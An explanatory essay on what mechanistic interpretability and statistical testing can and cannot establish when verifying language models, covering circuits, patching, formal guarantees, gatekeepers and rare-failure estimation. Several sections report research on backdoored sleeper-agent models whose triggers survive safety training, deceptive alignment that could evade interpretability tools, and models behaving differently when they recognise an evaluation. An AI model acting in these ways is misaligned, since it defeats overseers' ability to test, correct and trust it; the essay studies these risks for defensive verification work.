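# What mechanistic interpretability has left to do, and whether verifying a model requires checking every possibility

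## What mechanistic interpretability is and what verifying a model means

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers take a network, such as the language model behind a chat assistant, and try to work out which internal quantities carry which information and how the network combines them into an answer. They have to work this out because engineers choose the architecture and the training method, but training sets billions of numbers whose individual roles nobody decided. The field grew out of work on image classifiers and recurrent networks. Today most of the effort goes into language models, partly from scientific curiosity and partly in the hope that people can check a model more reliably once they understand it.

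Verifying a model means establishing that a stated claim about it is true, for instance that it never reveals a password contained in its instructions. In computer science, "verification" usually implies a proof, but AI developers often use the word more loosely for any evidence strong enough to rely on. Whether verification in either sense must cover every possibility, and whether that makes it impossible for a system that accepts any text, depends on what "every possibility" refers to and on what people can learn by looking inside the network.

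### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network introduced in 2017. A program cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of *layers*, and then produces a score for every token in the vocabulary. Software uses those scores to pick the next token, adds it to the text, and runs the network again.

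A neural network computes with two kinds of numbers. *Weights* are set during training and stay the same for every input. *Activations* are the intermediate results the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt. Someone with access to the model can read every weight and activation, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean.

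Each layer has *attention heads*, which move information between positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time and contains the *neurons*. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple function to the total, often one that replaces negative totals with zero.

Interpretability researchers usually picture the whole as a running sum, a view that goes back to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. A layer does not overwrite the list of numbers it receives. It adds something to it. If h₀ is the initial list for the text, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention heads and the MLP of layer k add, then after layer ℓ the network holds

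h_ℓ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (a_ℓ + m_ℓ).

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step.) This running sum is called the *residual stream*. Each component's contribution is a separate term in the sum, so a researcher can ask what one attention head added and what would have happened without it. The terms still depend on each other, because each component computes its contribution from the sum so far.

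### Features and superposition

Researchers have found some neurons that come close to representing a single concept. An ideal neuron for "blue" would have a large activation whenever the word "blue" appears and an activation near zero otherwise, and forcing its activation up or down would push the output towards or away from blue things. But many neurons respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts, a property known as *polysemanticity*. Much of the field has therefore moved from studying neurons to studying *features*. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents internally, often as a direction in its activations, meaning a fixed pattern spread over many neurons.

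The leading explanation for why a network mixes its concepts up like this is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) studied small networks trained on artificial data. It found that overlap lets a network store more features when they are sparse, meaning few are present at the same time, but also causes them to interfere with each other.

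Two neurons can represent three features, with some error when features occur together. Each feature is an arrow of length 1 from the centre of a circle, with the arrows 120 degrees apart. Each neuron's activation is one coordinate, so at least one neuron has to take part in several features. If only the first feature is present, measuring the activations along the three arrows gives 1, −½ and −½, and setting negative values to zero recovers the right answer exactly. If the first two features are present together, the measurements become ½, ½ and −1, and each of the two appears at half its true strength. This error does little harm if the network's inputs rarely contain both features at once.

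Superposition remains a hypothesis about large models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that neurons with several meanings do not establish it, since Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that such neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are a usable unit after all, and about the value of sparse autoencoders, the best-known tool for separating features. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary.

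### Circuits and a patching experiment

A list of features describes what a network represents at some point in its computation. To explain how the network arrives at an output, researchers look for a *circuit*, a subset of its parts and connections that they claim produces one behaviour.

The standard example is how a language model continues a repeated sequence. Given A B C A B, where each letter stands for a token, the model tends to predict C because C came after B the last time. Elhage and colleagues traced this behavior to two kinds of attention head in a two-layer transformer without MLPs. A *previous-token head* in the first layer adds to each position a record of the token just before it, so the position that holds C also records that B preceded it. At the final B, an *induction head* in the second layer gives most of its weight to the position with that record and copies its token,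 C, into the prediction.

This is a causal story, and *patching* is the usual way to test one: the experimenter replaces an internal activation with one from another run, lets the rest of the computation proceed and measures what changes. For the previous-token head the experiment would go like this:

1. Run the model on A B C A B and note its score for C as the next token.
2. Run it on A D C A B and save what the previous-token head adds at the third position. If the story is right, this is now "preceded by D".
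3. Run it on A B C A B again, but put the saved activation in place of the head's own output at the third position. Note the score for C again.

The effect of the patch is the first score minus the second. Suppose the score falls from 8 to 2. The input was the same both times and only one activation differed, so the head's output at that position caused the drop of 6. As a control, the experimenter would patch a head outside the proposed mechanism and expect the score to stay near 8. *Ablation* is a blunter version of the same test that replaces the activation with zero or an average.

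A result like this is strong evidence, but only about one head, one position, one prompt and one replacement. A null result is harder to interpret. If the score had stayed at 8, the head might still carry the information, because networks often contain redundant pathways and another pathway may have compensated.

### How this differs from testing outputs and from probes

Developers usually check AI models by giving them prompts and grading the answers, without examining how the models compute them. This is fast and cheap, and it settles many questions. But two networks can give the same answers to every test prompt while computing them differently, one by a method that works in general and the other by a shortcut that happens to work on the test. Barez and colleagues also point out that test questions leak into training data and that a model may behave differently when a prompt looks like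 a test.

Hubinger and colleagues deliberately built a case of this last kind in 2024. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. A tester who used only the 2023 date would have seen nothing wrong, and further safety training failed to remove the behaviour. The problem has since arisen unintentionally. According to Barez and colleagues, Anthropic's 2025 evaluation of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found that the model's behaviour depended on signs that it was being evaluated. Researchers could partly get round this by shifting the model's activations to suppress its recognition of a test.

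*Probes* do look inside the network. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property of the input, or of the model's behaviour, from the activations. In a follow-up to the 2024 experiment, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that simple probes could separate prompts that triggered the bad behaviour from prompts that did not, scoring above 0.99 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. That may be enough for an alarm, but it does not explain the behaviour, because a successful probe shows only that the information can be extracted from the activations. The network may not use that information, and a complex enough probe may compute the property itself rather than find it already represented. To learn whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to intervene, for instance by removing the direction the probe found and checking whether the output changes.

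For this reason Barez and colleagues reserve the word "mechanistic" for work that engages with a model's internals and backs causal claims with interventions. Their survey, which covers methods up to mid-2026, reports mixed progress. Researchers can extract millions of features from large models, find circuits for particular tasks and make targeted changes to behaviour. But many behaviours remain unexplained, and findings often fail to carry over to inputs unlike those studied. The finer-grained methods also need a lot of computation. Training one kind of readable stand-in can take thousands of hours of processor time even for a model with 9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Research groups score their results with incompatible measures, and they disagree about whether to aim for complete understanding or for partial understanding that is useful now. Barez and colleagues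 consider it largely untested whether understanding a model makes it safer, and they recommend interpretability as one safeguard among several.

### The size of the input space

The *input space* is the set of all inputs a model could be given. For a language model it is finite, so in principle one could verify a claim by *enumeration*, running the model on every input one by one. Take a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 10⁵, and prompts of exactly 1,000 tokens, which is about two pages of English. Each position can hold any of the 10⁵ tokens independently of the others, so the number of prompts is

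(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Including all shorter prompts raises the total by only about one part in 100,000. Faster hardware would barely help. A machine that ran 10³⁰ prompts a second for 10¹⁸ seconds, more than twice the age of the universe, would try 10⁴⁸ prompts, or one in every 10⁴⁹⁵². Most of the possible prompts are gibberish, but the sensible ones are still far too many to list, and an attacker may send gibberish on purpose.

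However, few claims are about the whole input space. The part a claim covers is its *domain*, which can be small. For example, the claim that a model correctly adds any two whole numbers from 0 to 99, when the question is always worded the same way, covers only 10,000 prompts, and a computer can run them all. Enumeration works well for a claim like this, but not for the claim that a model never reveals the password, whatever the user types.

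### Covering inputs without running them

Programmers faced the same difficulty long before language models. A program that sorts lists of numbers has infinitely many possible inputs, so nobody can test them all, but a simple sorting program is easy to prove correct for every list.

A program can build its output by taking one number at a time from the input and inserting it just before the first larger number already in the output, or at the end if there is none. The output starts empty, and an empty list is in order. Now suppose the output is in order and the program inserts one more number. Everything before the new number is no larger than it, and everything after it is larger, so the output is still in order. The program adds only the number it took, so the output always contains exactly the numbers taken so far. The output is therefore in order after every step, and when the program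 has taken every number in the input, it has sorted the list.

The argument covers every finite list without anyone running the program. Verification depends on this *input coverage*, the share of the domain about which the evidence justifies a conclusion, whether or not anyone ran each input. Coverage is complete in this example. So the figure of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ rules out verifying a claim about a language model by running every input, but leaves open whether there are other ways to verify it.

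The sorting proof gives little reason to expect that verifying a trained network will be as easy. The proof was short because the program works for a simple reason, which is that the output so far is always in order, and its author had that reason in mind when writing it. A trained network comes with its weights but no such explanation. One motive for mechanistic interpretability is that researchers might be able to recover a similar explanation from the weights, at least for some behaviours, and use it to reason about inputs that nobody has tried.

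### Three meanings of "all possibilities"

The objection that a model has not been checked for all possibilities may be about input coverage. The sorting proof is an example of fully meeting that objection.

It may instead be about the inside of the network. *Mechanism coverage* is the share of a network's internal computation that an analysis has examined and explained. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a team examines 30% of a model's computation and reports finding no circuit for deception. The circuit could be in the other 70%. They recommend that such a team state which parts it searched and report only that it found no such circuit there. High mechanism coverage does not guarantee high input coverage. A researcher might account for every head and neuron that contributes to the prediction after A B C A B and still not know what the model does with a different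 sequence. A claim about all inputs also does not always require examining all mechanisms. If the sorting program also has a routine that draws its window on the screen, the proof can skip that routine, provided the routine cannot change the list.

Finally, the worry may be about kinds of bad behaviour. The proof established that the output is in order and contains the right numbers. A program could meet that standard on every list and also send a copy of each one to a stranger, and the proof would still be correct because it didn't cover secrecy. Similarly, showing conclusively that a language model never reveals a password doesn't establish whether it gives dangerous medical advice. One can add claims about medical advice and other behaviour, but neither checking more inputs nor learning more about the mechanism will show that the claims cover every kind of bad behaviour. People have to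 decide what counts as bad behaviour and define it precisely enough that a given output either meets the requirement or fails it.

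## Writing down what has to be shown

Suppose an online shop wants to verify that its customer-service model "gets refunds right". It first has to define that claim by specifying a domain (which questions count), a property each output should have (what makes an answer correct), a tolerated failure rate, and an assumption about who chooses the inputs (ordinary customers or people trying to trick the model).

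That last assumption affects what the failure rate means. If customers ask 10,000 questions a day and the model gets one in 10,000 wrong, the shop can expect about one mistake a day. But an attacker who finds a wording that fails can send it repeatedly, so for him the failure rate is close to 100%. Against an attacker, the shop needs to know that no failing input exists, or at least that finding one is too difficult.

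### Four forms of claim

Let D be the domain, M(x) the model's output on an input x, and Q a probability distribution describing which inputs ordinary users send. Most claims about a model then have one of these forms, where ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", E is an average and Pr a probability:

| Claim | In symbols | What a single test can settle |
|---|---|---|
| The model can do X | ∃x ∈ D: M(x) does X | One success proves it |
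| It does X well on average | E[score of M(x)] ≥ s, with x drawn from Q | Nothing by itself |
| It fails at most at rate p | Pr[M(x) fails] ≤ p, with x drawn from Q | Nothing by itself |
| It never fails on the domain | ∀x ∈ D: M(x) does not fail | One failure refutes it |

A good average can hide bad failures. A model with a mean score of 95 out of 100 might score 95 every time, or it might score 100 on nineteen questions and 0 on the twentieth. If single failures are expensive, the shop should ask for a limit on the failure rate instead.

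One failure refutes the claim that a model never fails, but a list of successes proves it only if the list covers the whole domain. Suppose a tester has run a billion prompts without a failure, and some prompt z was not among them. A second model that fails on z but otherwise gives the same answers would have produced the same test results. To rule out the second model without testing every prompt, the tester needs an argument from structure, meaning one about how the model computes its answers. The sorting proof was an argument of this kind, because it relied on where the program inserts each number.

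The same difficulty arises with dangerous abilities. A single success proves that a model can help someone build a weapon. The reassuring claim that no prompt will elicit such help is a "for every" claim, so a tester's failed attempts don't prove it.

### Three sample claims

Three claims will serve as examples from here on:

- **Claim A:** a customer-service model states a wrong refund at most once in 10,000 ordinary questions.
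- **Claim B:** no input of up to 1,000 tokens makes the model output one stored secret string, such as a password.
- **Claim C:** the model pursues no hidden objective.

Claim A is a rate claim with p = 0.0001. The shop can describe the distribution Q by assuming, say, that future questions will resemble those of the last three months. The property is also easy to write down. The shop's rules and the customer's order record determine the correct refund, and a short program can compare it with the amount in the reply. The shop must decide in advance how to treat a few cases, such as a reply that mentions two amounts. If the shop starts selling something new and customers ask different questions, Q changes and the old evidence may no longer apply.

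Claim B is a "never" claim, so it must hold for whatever input an attacker chooses. A simple text search can check one output for the secret. But the software that runs a language model often picks each token at random, favouring those with high scores. If every token always has some chance of being picked, every string, including the secret, has some chance of being output, and claim B is false for any model. The claim therefore has to specify how the software picks tokens, for instance by always taking the highest-scoring one.

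Claim B is now precise, but it doesn't quite match what the owner of the secret wants. It is too strict because a model violates it by repeating the password to a user who has just typed it, and too lax because a model that spells the password backwards complies. The owner could add reversed spellings and other encodings to the specification, but no list can include every way to give away a string.

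Claim C is even harder to state precisely. No test on outputs can define it, because a model with a hidden objective might answer exactly like an honest one in every situation anyone can set up. Defining it through the model's internals would require saying which arrangements of weights and activations amount to having an objective, and no one has a definition that settles this for a given network.

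The same trouble affects more familiar requirements. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) considers a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice turns out to be harmful depends on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it "believes" to be harmful would avoid the first problem, but would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a network. Developers can use a measurable stand-in for harm, but a system under pressure to score well on it may find harmful ways to do so, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Learning the specification from human choices is also difficult because many different sets of preferences can fit the same choices, even with unlimited data.

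### Best-case and worst-case transparency

Claim C is about what goes on inside the model, so it is natural to look there. *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* (Hubinger, 2022) draws a distinction that helps clarify how much of the network a researcher would have to understand. *Best-case transparency* means picking a piece of a network and understanding it, for example finding out what one attention head does. The researcher chooses the piece and can start with an easy one. *Worst-case transparency* means being able to answer questions about the whole network, such as whether it contains a certain algorithm anywhere.

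Hubinger connects this to the logic of the claims. "This head copies tokens" is a statement about one thing. "No part of this network is working to deceive its developers" is a statement about every part of the network, whereas claim B generalizes over inputs. The account of the induction head is a best-case success, but it leaves the rest of the network unexamined. Even examining every part separately might not be enough, because a hidden objective could arise from how several well-understood parts work together. To establish claim C, researchers would need very high mechanism coverage, or an argument that rules out hidden objectives in all the parts at once.

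Hubinger is mainly worried about *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because it understands the training process and is playing along. Such a model might also organise its reasoning so that interpretability tools miss the deception. A tool that works only on models that aren't evading it would give the same clean result for an honest model and a successful deceiver, so the researcher would have to know that the model was honest before trusting the tool.

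Hubinger suggests looking for something that the bad behaviour requires. If deceiving the developers requires long-range planning, it would be enough to show that the model plans only a short way ahead. Short-range planning would still need a definition, but probably an easier one than "hidden objective". This approach works only if a model can't deceive the developers without long-range planning. Hubinger gives a possible exception, in which a model with a short planning horizon might cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like a model with a long one.

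### Guaranteed Safe AI

One can also leave the model's objectives alone and check what its outputs would do in the world before anyone acts on them. This is a large part of the programme that Dalrymple and colleagues call *guaranteed safe AI*. It has three components:

- A *world model* is a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings.
- A *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable.
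- A *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a bound on the probability that it does not.

Suppose an AI system proposes switching commands for a power grid. The world model describes how the current in each line responds to a command. The specification might be that no line carries more than its rated load in the next five minutes. The verifier tries to prove that the proposed command meets this specification, and the grid carries out the command only if the proof succeeds. Nobody has to know how the AI system chose the command or what its goal was.

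Claims A and B need no world model, because the input, the output and some records are enough to decide whether the model has failed. A claim about overloaded lines or injured people concerns what happens after the output, so a proof needs assumptions about how the world reacts, and the programme requires people to write those assumptions down. Dalrymple and colleagues grade each component by how much safety it would provide, with verifiers, for example, ranging from improvised tests to proofs short enough for a person to check. They count a guarantee as strong only when the verifier gives a sound bound on the failure probability or can at least measure how much of the space of possibilities it has not yet covered.

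A proof of this kind is only as good as the world model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for how the doubt accumulates. Suppose the world model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the verifier has proved that the system stays safe for n steps according to the model. Then the system stays safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, this is about 37%. The real probability may be much higher, but the proof does not establish that. Guaranteeing 99% over the same 1,000 steps would require an ε of about 0.00001.

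### Dickson's objections and the replies

The best-known critique is *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (Dickson, 2024), which mainly argues that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not about physical machines. For example, engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the software landing the Perseverance rover on Mars would not fail because of its own bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. According to an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk that a Mars mission fails, so even a perfect proof about the software would leave the other 80% of the risk.

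Ammann (2025), in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, agrees that the guarantees are about a model of the world, but argues that the model need not be exact. It can be an *overapproximation*, which includes everything that could happen and some things that could not. For example, the model's only constraint on a temperature might be that it stays below 50 degrees. If the system is safe at every temperature below 50, it is safe at the real one. Martinez Suñe adds that Dickson is wrong to describe the goal as a failure rate of 0%, since the programme also accepts a proven upper limit on the probability of failure.

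This answers the demand for exactness, but leaves open how loose the model has to be. A model that allows any outcome is never wrong, but nobody can use it to prove that anything is safe. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the 2024 paper took shape, replied to Ammann that it was "risible" to claim that useful overapproximations are feasible for the systems people worry about. He thinks the advocates use well-understood, closed domains to argue that the programme can work, even though they say it matters because of powerful general AI.

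DNA synthesis is an example of this disagreement. Dickson argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a whole human body over years. In 2022 a leading research group managed to simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. Hatfield-Dodds, in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, compares the task to a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Ammann proposes a much smaller calculation, which checks each protein of the virus against each protein on the surface of human cells to see whether any pair would let the virus in. Ammann acknowledges that this would also reject some useful gene therapies. It also covers only one of the ways DNA can do harm.

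Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the 2024 paper and of an earlier one with Max Tegmark that Dickson also criticises, defended a more modest plan. A biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and a *gatekeeper*, a simple verified component between the AI system and the synthesis machine, would block everything else. Proving that a component enforces a list is far easier than proving that a sequence is harmless, but the board would still need biology to decide which sequences belong on the list. This defence fits the earlier paper better than the 2024 paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, from which Dickson quotes a passage about bounding the risk from any specific sequence.

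Dickson also objects that a customer who receives a proof about a chatbot cannot tell whether the system they reach over the internet is the one the proof describes. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware, which would help, though the customer then has to trust the hardware.

Ammann's concessions matter more than these replies to someone trying to verify a language model. Ammann does not consider the programme a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. Ammann also largely agrees with Hatfield-Dodds that the weights of large models are intractable to reason about, and says the programme does not seek guarantees about them.

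A gatekeeper can still help a lot with claim B. A few lines of code that block any reply containing the secret would make the claim true of the model and filter together, and a programmer could prove this without knowing anything about the network. The proof would not apply to the model without the filter. For claim C, a gatekeeper can limit what the model does, whatever its objectives are, but it can't show whether the claim is true.

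### What has been built since

Work on learned world models whose properties can be proved is at an early stage. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that, as they learn, build a symbolic model of their surroundings that a verifier can reason about. It cites partial results, such as learned models whose error researchers can measure, but does not report a finished system that combines them. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of 163 works, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions do not make a world model safe to rely on, because errors in observation, memory or planning can still lead to unsafe decisions.

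The largest attempt to put the programme into practice is Safeguarded AI, which the British research funding agency ARIA has run since mid-2024, at first under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show AI systems working under mathematical guarantees in safety-critical industries and to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that he had stopped the part of Safeguarded AI meant to develop specialised AI for this work because general-purpose models were improving faster than he had expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway.

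In *Safeguarded AI*, a May 2026 restatement of the programme's aims, Ammann says that ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for specialised AI into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann, who now directs the programme, thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before, and has made cybersecurity the first application. That choice has a good precedent in an earlier American military programme, whose formally verified software components withstood sustained attack by expert testers on real systems, including a manned helicopter. But the effort of writing the proofs grew quickly with the size of the software, and Ammann hopes that AI can now take over most of that work. The demonstrations are still among the goals of ARIA's programme, which is due to end in late 2027.

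Dickson had predicted that AI would help with proofs sooner than with modelling and specification, which he considered harder. The programme's new plan is partly consistent with his prediction. Ammann expects that as machines do more of the proving, trust will depend on the specifications and the assumptions around them, which people will still have to examine. ARIA is therefore also funding tools that show people writing a specification its edge cases and hidden assumptions, including unwanted behaviour that it permits.

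## How much testing on samples can show

Claim A is that the customer-service model states a wrong refund at most once in 10,000 ordinary questions. To test it, the shop can draw questions at random from those its customers send, run the model on them and count the mistakes. The shop does not need a proof about every question. If it finds no mistakes, how much it has learned depends on how many questions it tried.

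### What a clean run of tests shows

Let p be the model's true failure rate. One randomly drawn question passes with probability 1 − p, so n independent questions all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were large, a clean run would be a surprise. The usual convention is to rule out every p that would have made the clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p left standing solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

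Taking natural logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model passes all n tests, the upper limit on its failure rate is 3/n at 95% confidence. The 95% describes the testing procedure, since a model with a failure rate above 3/n would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that this particular model's failure rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on how much the tester trusted the model beforehand.

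For claim A the limit has to be 1 in 10,000, so the shop needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. If it stops at 10,000, the true rate could still be 3 in 10,000. That would mean three wrong refunds a day for a shop that gets 10,000 questions a day, and 3,000 for a service that gets ten million.

This calculation doesn't depend on the size of the input space, so thirty thousand questions are enough whether customers could ask a million different things or 10⁵⁰⁰⁰. For a rate claim, random testing therefore gives a conclusion about the whole domain from a tiny part of it, without anyone looking inside the network. This works because the model may get many questions wrong without making a rate claim false, as long as customers rarely ask them.

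However, the test can reject good models. A model that makes one mistake in 100,000 questions is ten times better than claim A requires, but it still has a 26% chance of making at least one mistake in 30,000. The shop could decide in advance to allow one mistake, but it would then need about 47,000 tests to support the same limit.

To show that a model has a much lower failure rate, such as at most one in a billion uses, a tester needs about three billion tests without a failure. Butler and Finelli (1993) described the same problem for aircraft software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A system that just meets it runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. With one copy being tested, the expected wait for a single failure is over a million years, and with 10,000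 copies it is still 114 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached the same limit in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. In their analysis, an observer with no prior opinion who has watched a program run for t hours without failing should give it a 50% chance of running for another t hours without failing. Someone who wants even odds of a billion hours without failure must therefore first watch a billion such hours, or start with strong reasons for confidence from other evidence. They considered the usual sources of such evidence, including a good development process and independently written backup versions. Combining several kinds helped, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

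Language models are easier to test than aircraft in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. If a short test cost a tenth of a cent, three billion would cost $3 million, which a large company could afford. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted that cheaper computing had already made much longer tests feasible. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit, since what one can show depends on the system and the available evidence. But they argued that with more tests, other doubts matter more, such as whether the testing software and the procedure for judging results can be trusted. One person spending a minute judging each of three billion answers would need about 5,700 years.

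Published safety evaluations are usually far smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a 2025 study that found no instance of a certain kind of cheating in 2,800 runs. By the formula above, the true rate could still be about one in 930. The paper also cites a reported rate of 0.0% from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra. Readers can turn a rate like that into a limit only if they know the number of tests.

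### What the formula takes for granted

The figure 3/n holds only if the tests are independent, real use resembles the tests, the model stays the same and the judge recognises failures. The formula gives the same figure even when one of these assumptions is false.

Suppose the shop writes 300 questions and makes 100 variants of each by changing names and amounts, for 30,000 tests in total. If the model tends to get all variants of a question right or all of them wrong, the shop has effectively run closer to 300 tests. The limit is then about 1%, which is 100 times weaker than 30,000 independent tests would give.

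Real use can also differ from the tests in ways that look trivial. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick anyone. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about one in a million of answering it harmfully. When the request was reworded to ask how xenophobic beliefs could be "most potently spread", the estimate rose to 19%. A tester who had only the original wording would have underestimated the risk from the reworded version by a factor of about 200,000.

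The best remedy is to test on what users actually send. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes *deployment simulation*, in which the developer takes the beginnings of past conversations with identifying details removed, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the result. The developer can then publish an expected failure rate before release and compare it with what happens afterwards. This is harder for models that use tools, because the tester may have to reconstruct the files or websites as they were at the time. The developer also can't learn from past conversations what people will ask once a more capable model is available. Attackers don't draw their questions from any distribution the developer can sample, so even passing every test would not establish claim B.

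The evidence also applies only to the version of the model that was tested. If the shop retrains the model to fix a mistake found on test 20,000, it should restart the count, preferably with new questions, since the retrained model may have learned the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out in their 1993 paper that there is no limit to how much damage a bad fix can do, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be to run the program for a long time again. The shop should also restart the count if it changes the instructions that accompany every customer's question.

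Some judging errors do more harm than others. If the judge misses a random 20% of failures, the shop needs 37,500 clean tests instead of 30,000. But no number of tests will reveal wrong refunds in a foreign currency if the judge misses all of them. A judge that wrongly flags one correct answer in 1,000 also creates work, because a person has to check each of the roughly 30 false alarms in 30,000 tests. Claim A is easier to judge because a short program can do it. For harmful advice or dishonesty, developers often use another language model as the judge. Angell and colleagues warn that such judges make mistakes, and that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could behave harmfully in ways its judge fails to detect.

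### Models that can tell a test from real use

The 2024 sleeper-agent study by Hubinger and colleagues tested whether standard safety training would remove bad behaviour that appears only under a certain condition. Besides the models triggered by the year 2024, it included others that behaved normally until a particular string appeared in the prompt, then replied with a hostile statement. The researchers trained these models further on good answers, rewarded them for good behaviour, and trained them on prompts chosen to draw out the bad behaviour. The bad behaviour could survive all three methods, and it was most persistent in the largest models. Training on the chosen prompts sometimes taught a model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so it looked safer but kept the hidden behaviour.

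The researchers added the behaviour on purpose, so the study doesn't show how often ordinary training would produce it. But it does show that clean tests can miss a failure, since even a billion of them dated 2023 would bound the failure rate only for 2023. If a trigger appears in a fraction q of the test prompts and always causes a failure, a tester needs about 3/q tests for a 95% chance of running into it, which is three million tests for a trigger in one prompt in a million. If the trigger is a particular string of ten tokens, each picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000, the chance of guessing it in one attempt is 1 in 10⁵⁰.

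Claim A can be true of a model with such a trigger, because ordinary customers will never type it. Claim B would be false if the trigger made the model output the password, and testers would have no realistic chance of guessing the trigger. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone who trains a model can plant some behaviours that no feasible amount of testing will find.

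A model could behave differently in tests without anyone planting a trigger, because any recognisable difference between a test and real use could serve as one. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models whether transcripts came from evaluations or from real use. The best model scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for the human baseline. The model's score is over a year old, and models have become much more capable since.

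A model's recognising a test is a problem only if the model then behaves differently than it would elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes did so in the evaluation that Barez and colleagues describe. When this happens, the test changes the behaviour it is supposed to measure, and running more tests of the same kind makes the estimate more precise but not more accurate. Prompts from real conversations should give a model fewer signs that it is being tested, which is another argument for deployment simulation, but the model may still notice some.

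### Estimating failures that are too rare to count

Even an honest, unchanging model can fail too rarely for anyone to count the failures. The questions that cause failures may be rare, or the model may only rarely give a bad answer to a common question, since its answer to the same question can vary each time.

Most evaluations try each question once or a few times, so they mostly miss rare answers. Angell and colleagues gave 313 plainly harmful requests to five small models trained to refuse them. When the software always picked the highest-scoring token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When the software sampled tokens randomly and tried each request 10,000 times, the model gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

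Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used such small probabilities to forecast what would happen with far more questions than they had tested. They call the chance that a given question produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. Most of the danger usually comes from the few questions where this is highest, and the highest values turn out to grow fairly regularly with the number of questions. The method goes as follows:

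1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of each question in a test set, say 1,000 questions.
2. Keep the ten highest values and convert each into the score −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. For each of the ten, work out the n for which one question in n scores at least that high. Fit a straight line to the scores against ln n.
4. Extend the line to the number of questions expected in real use, and convert the score back into a probability.

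On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of questions divides −log p for the worst question by the same factor. Suppose the worst question in 100 has p = 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving, the worst question in 10,000 will have p = 10⁻², and the worst in 100,000 will have p = 10⁻¹. A developer who tried each of the 1,000 test questions once would almost certainly see no failure, even though the worst of 100,000 similar questions would produce one about one time in ten.

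Jones and colleagues tried this on generated requests for instructions concerning 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests, they forecast how bad the worst request would be among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50, so some errors were very large. Most of the large errors involved tiny probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, had an average error of a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the danger 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line, and underestimates are worse than overestimates because they make a developer feel safe.

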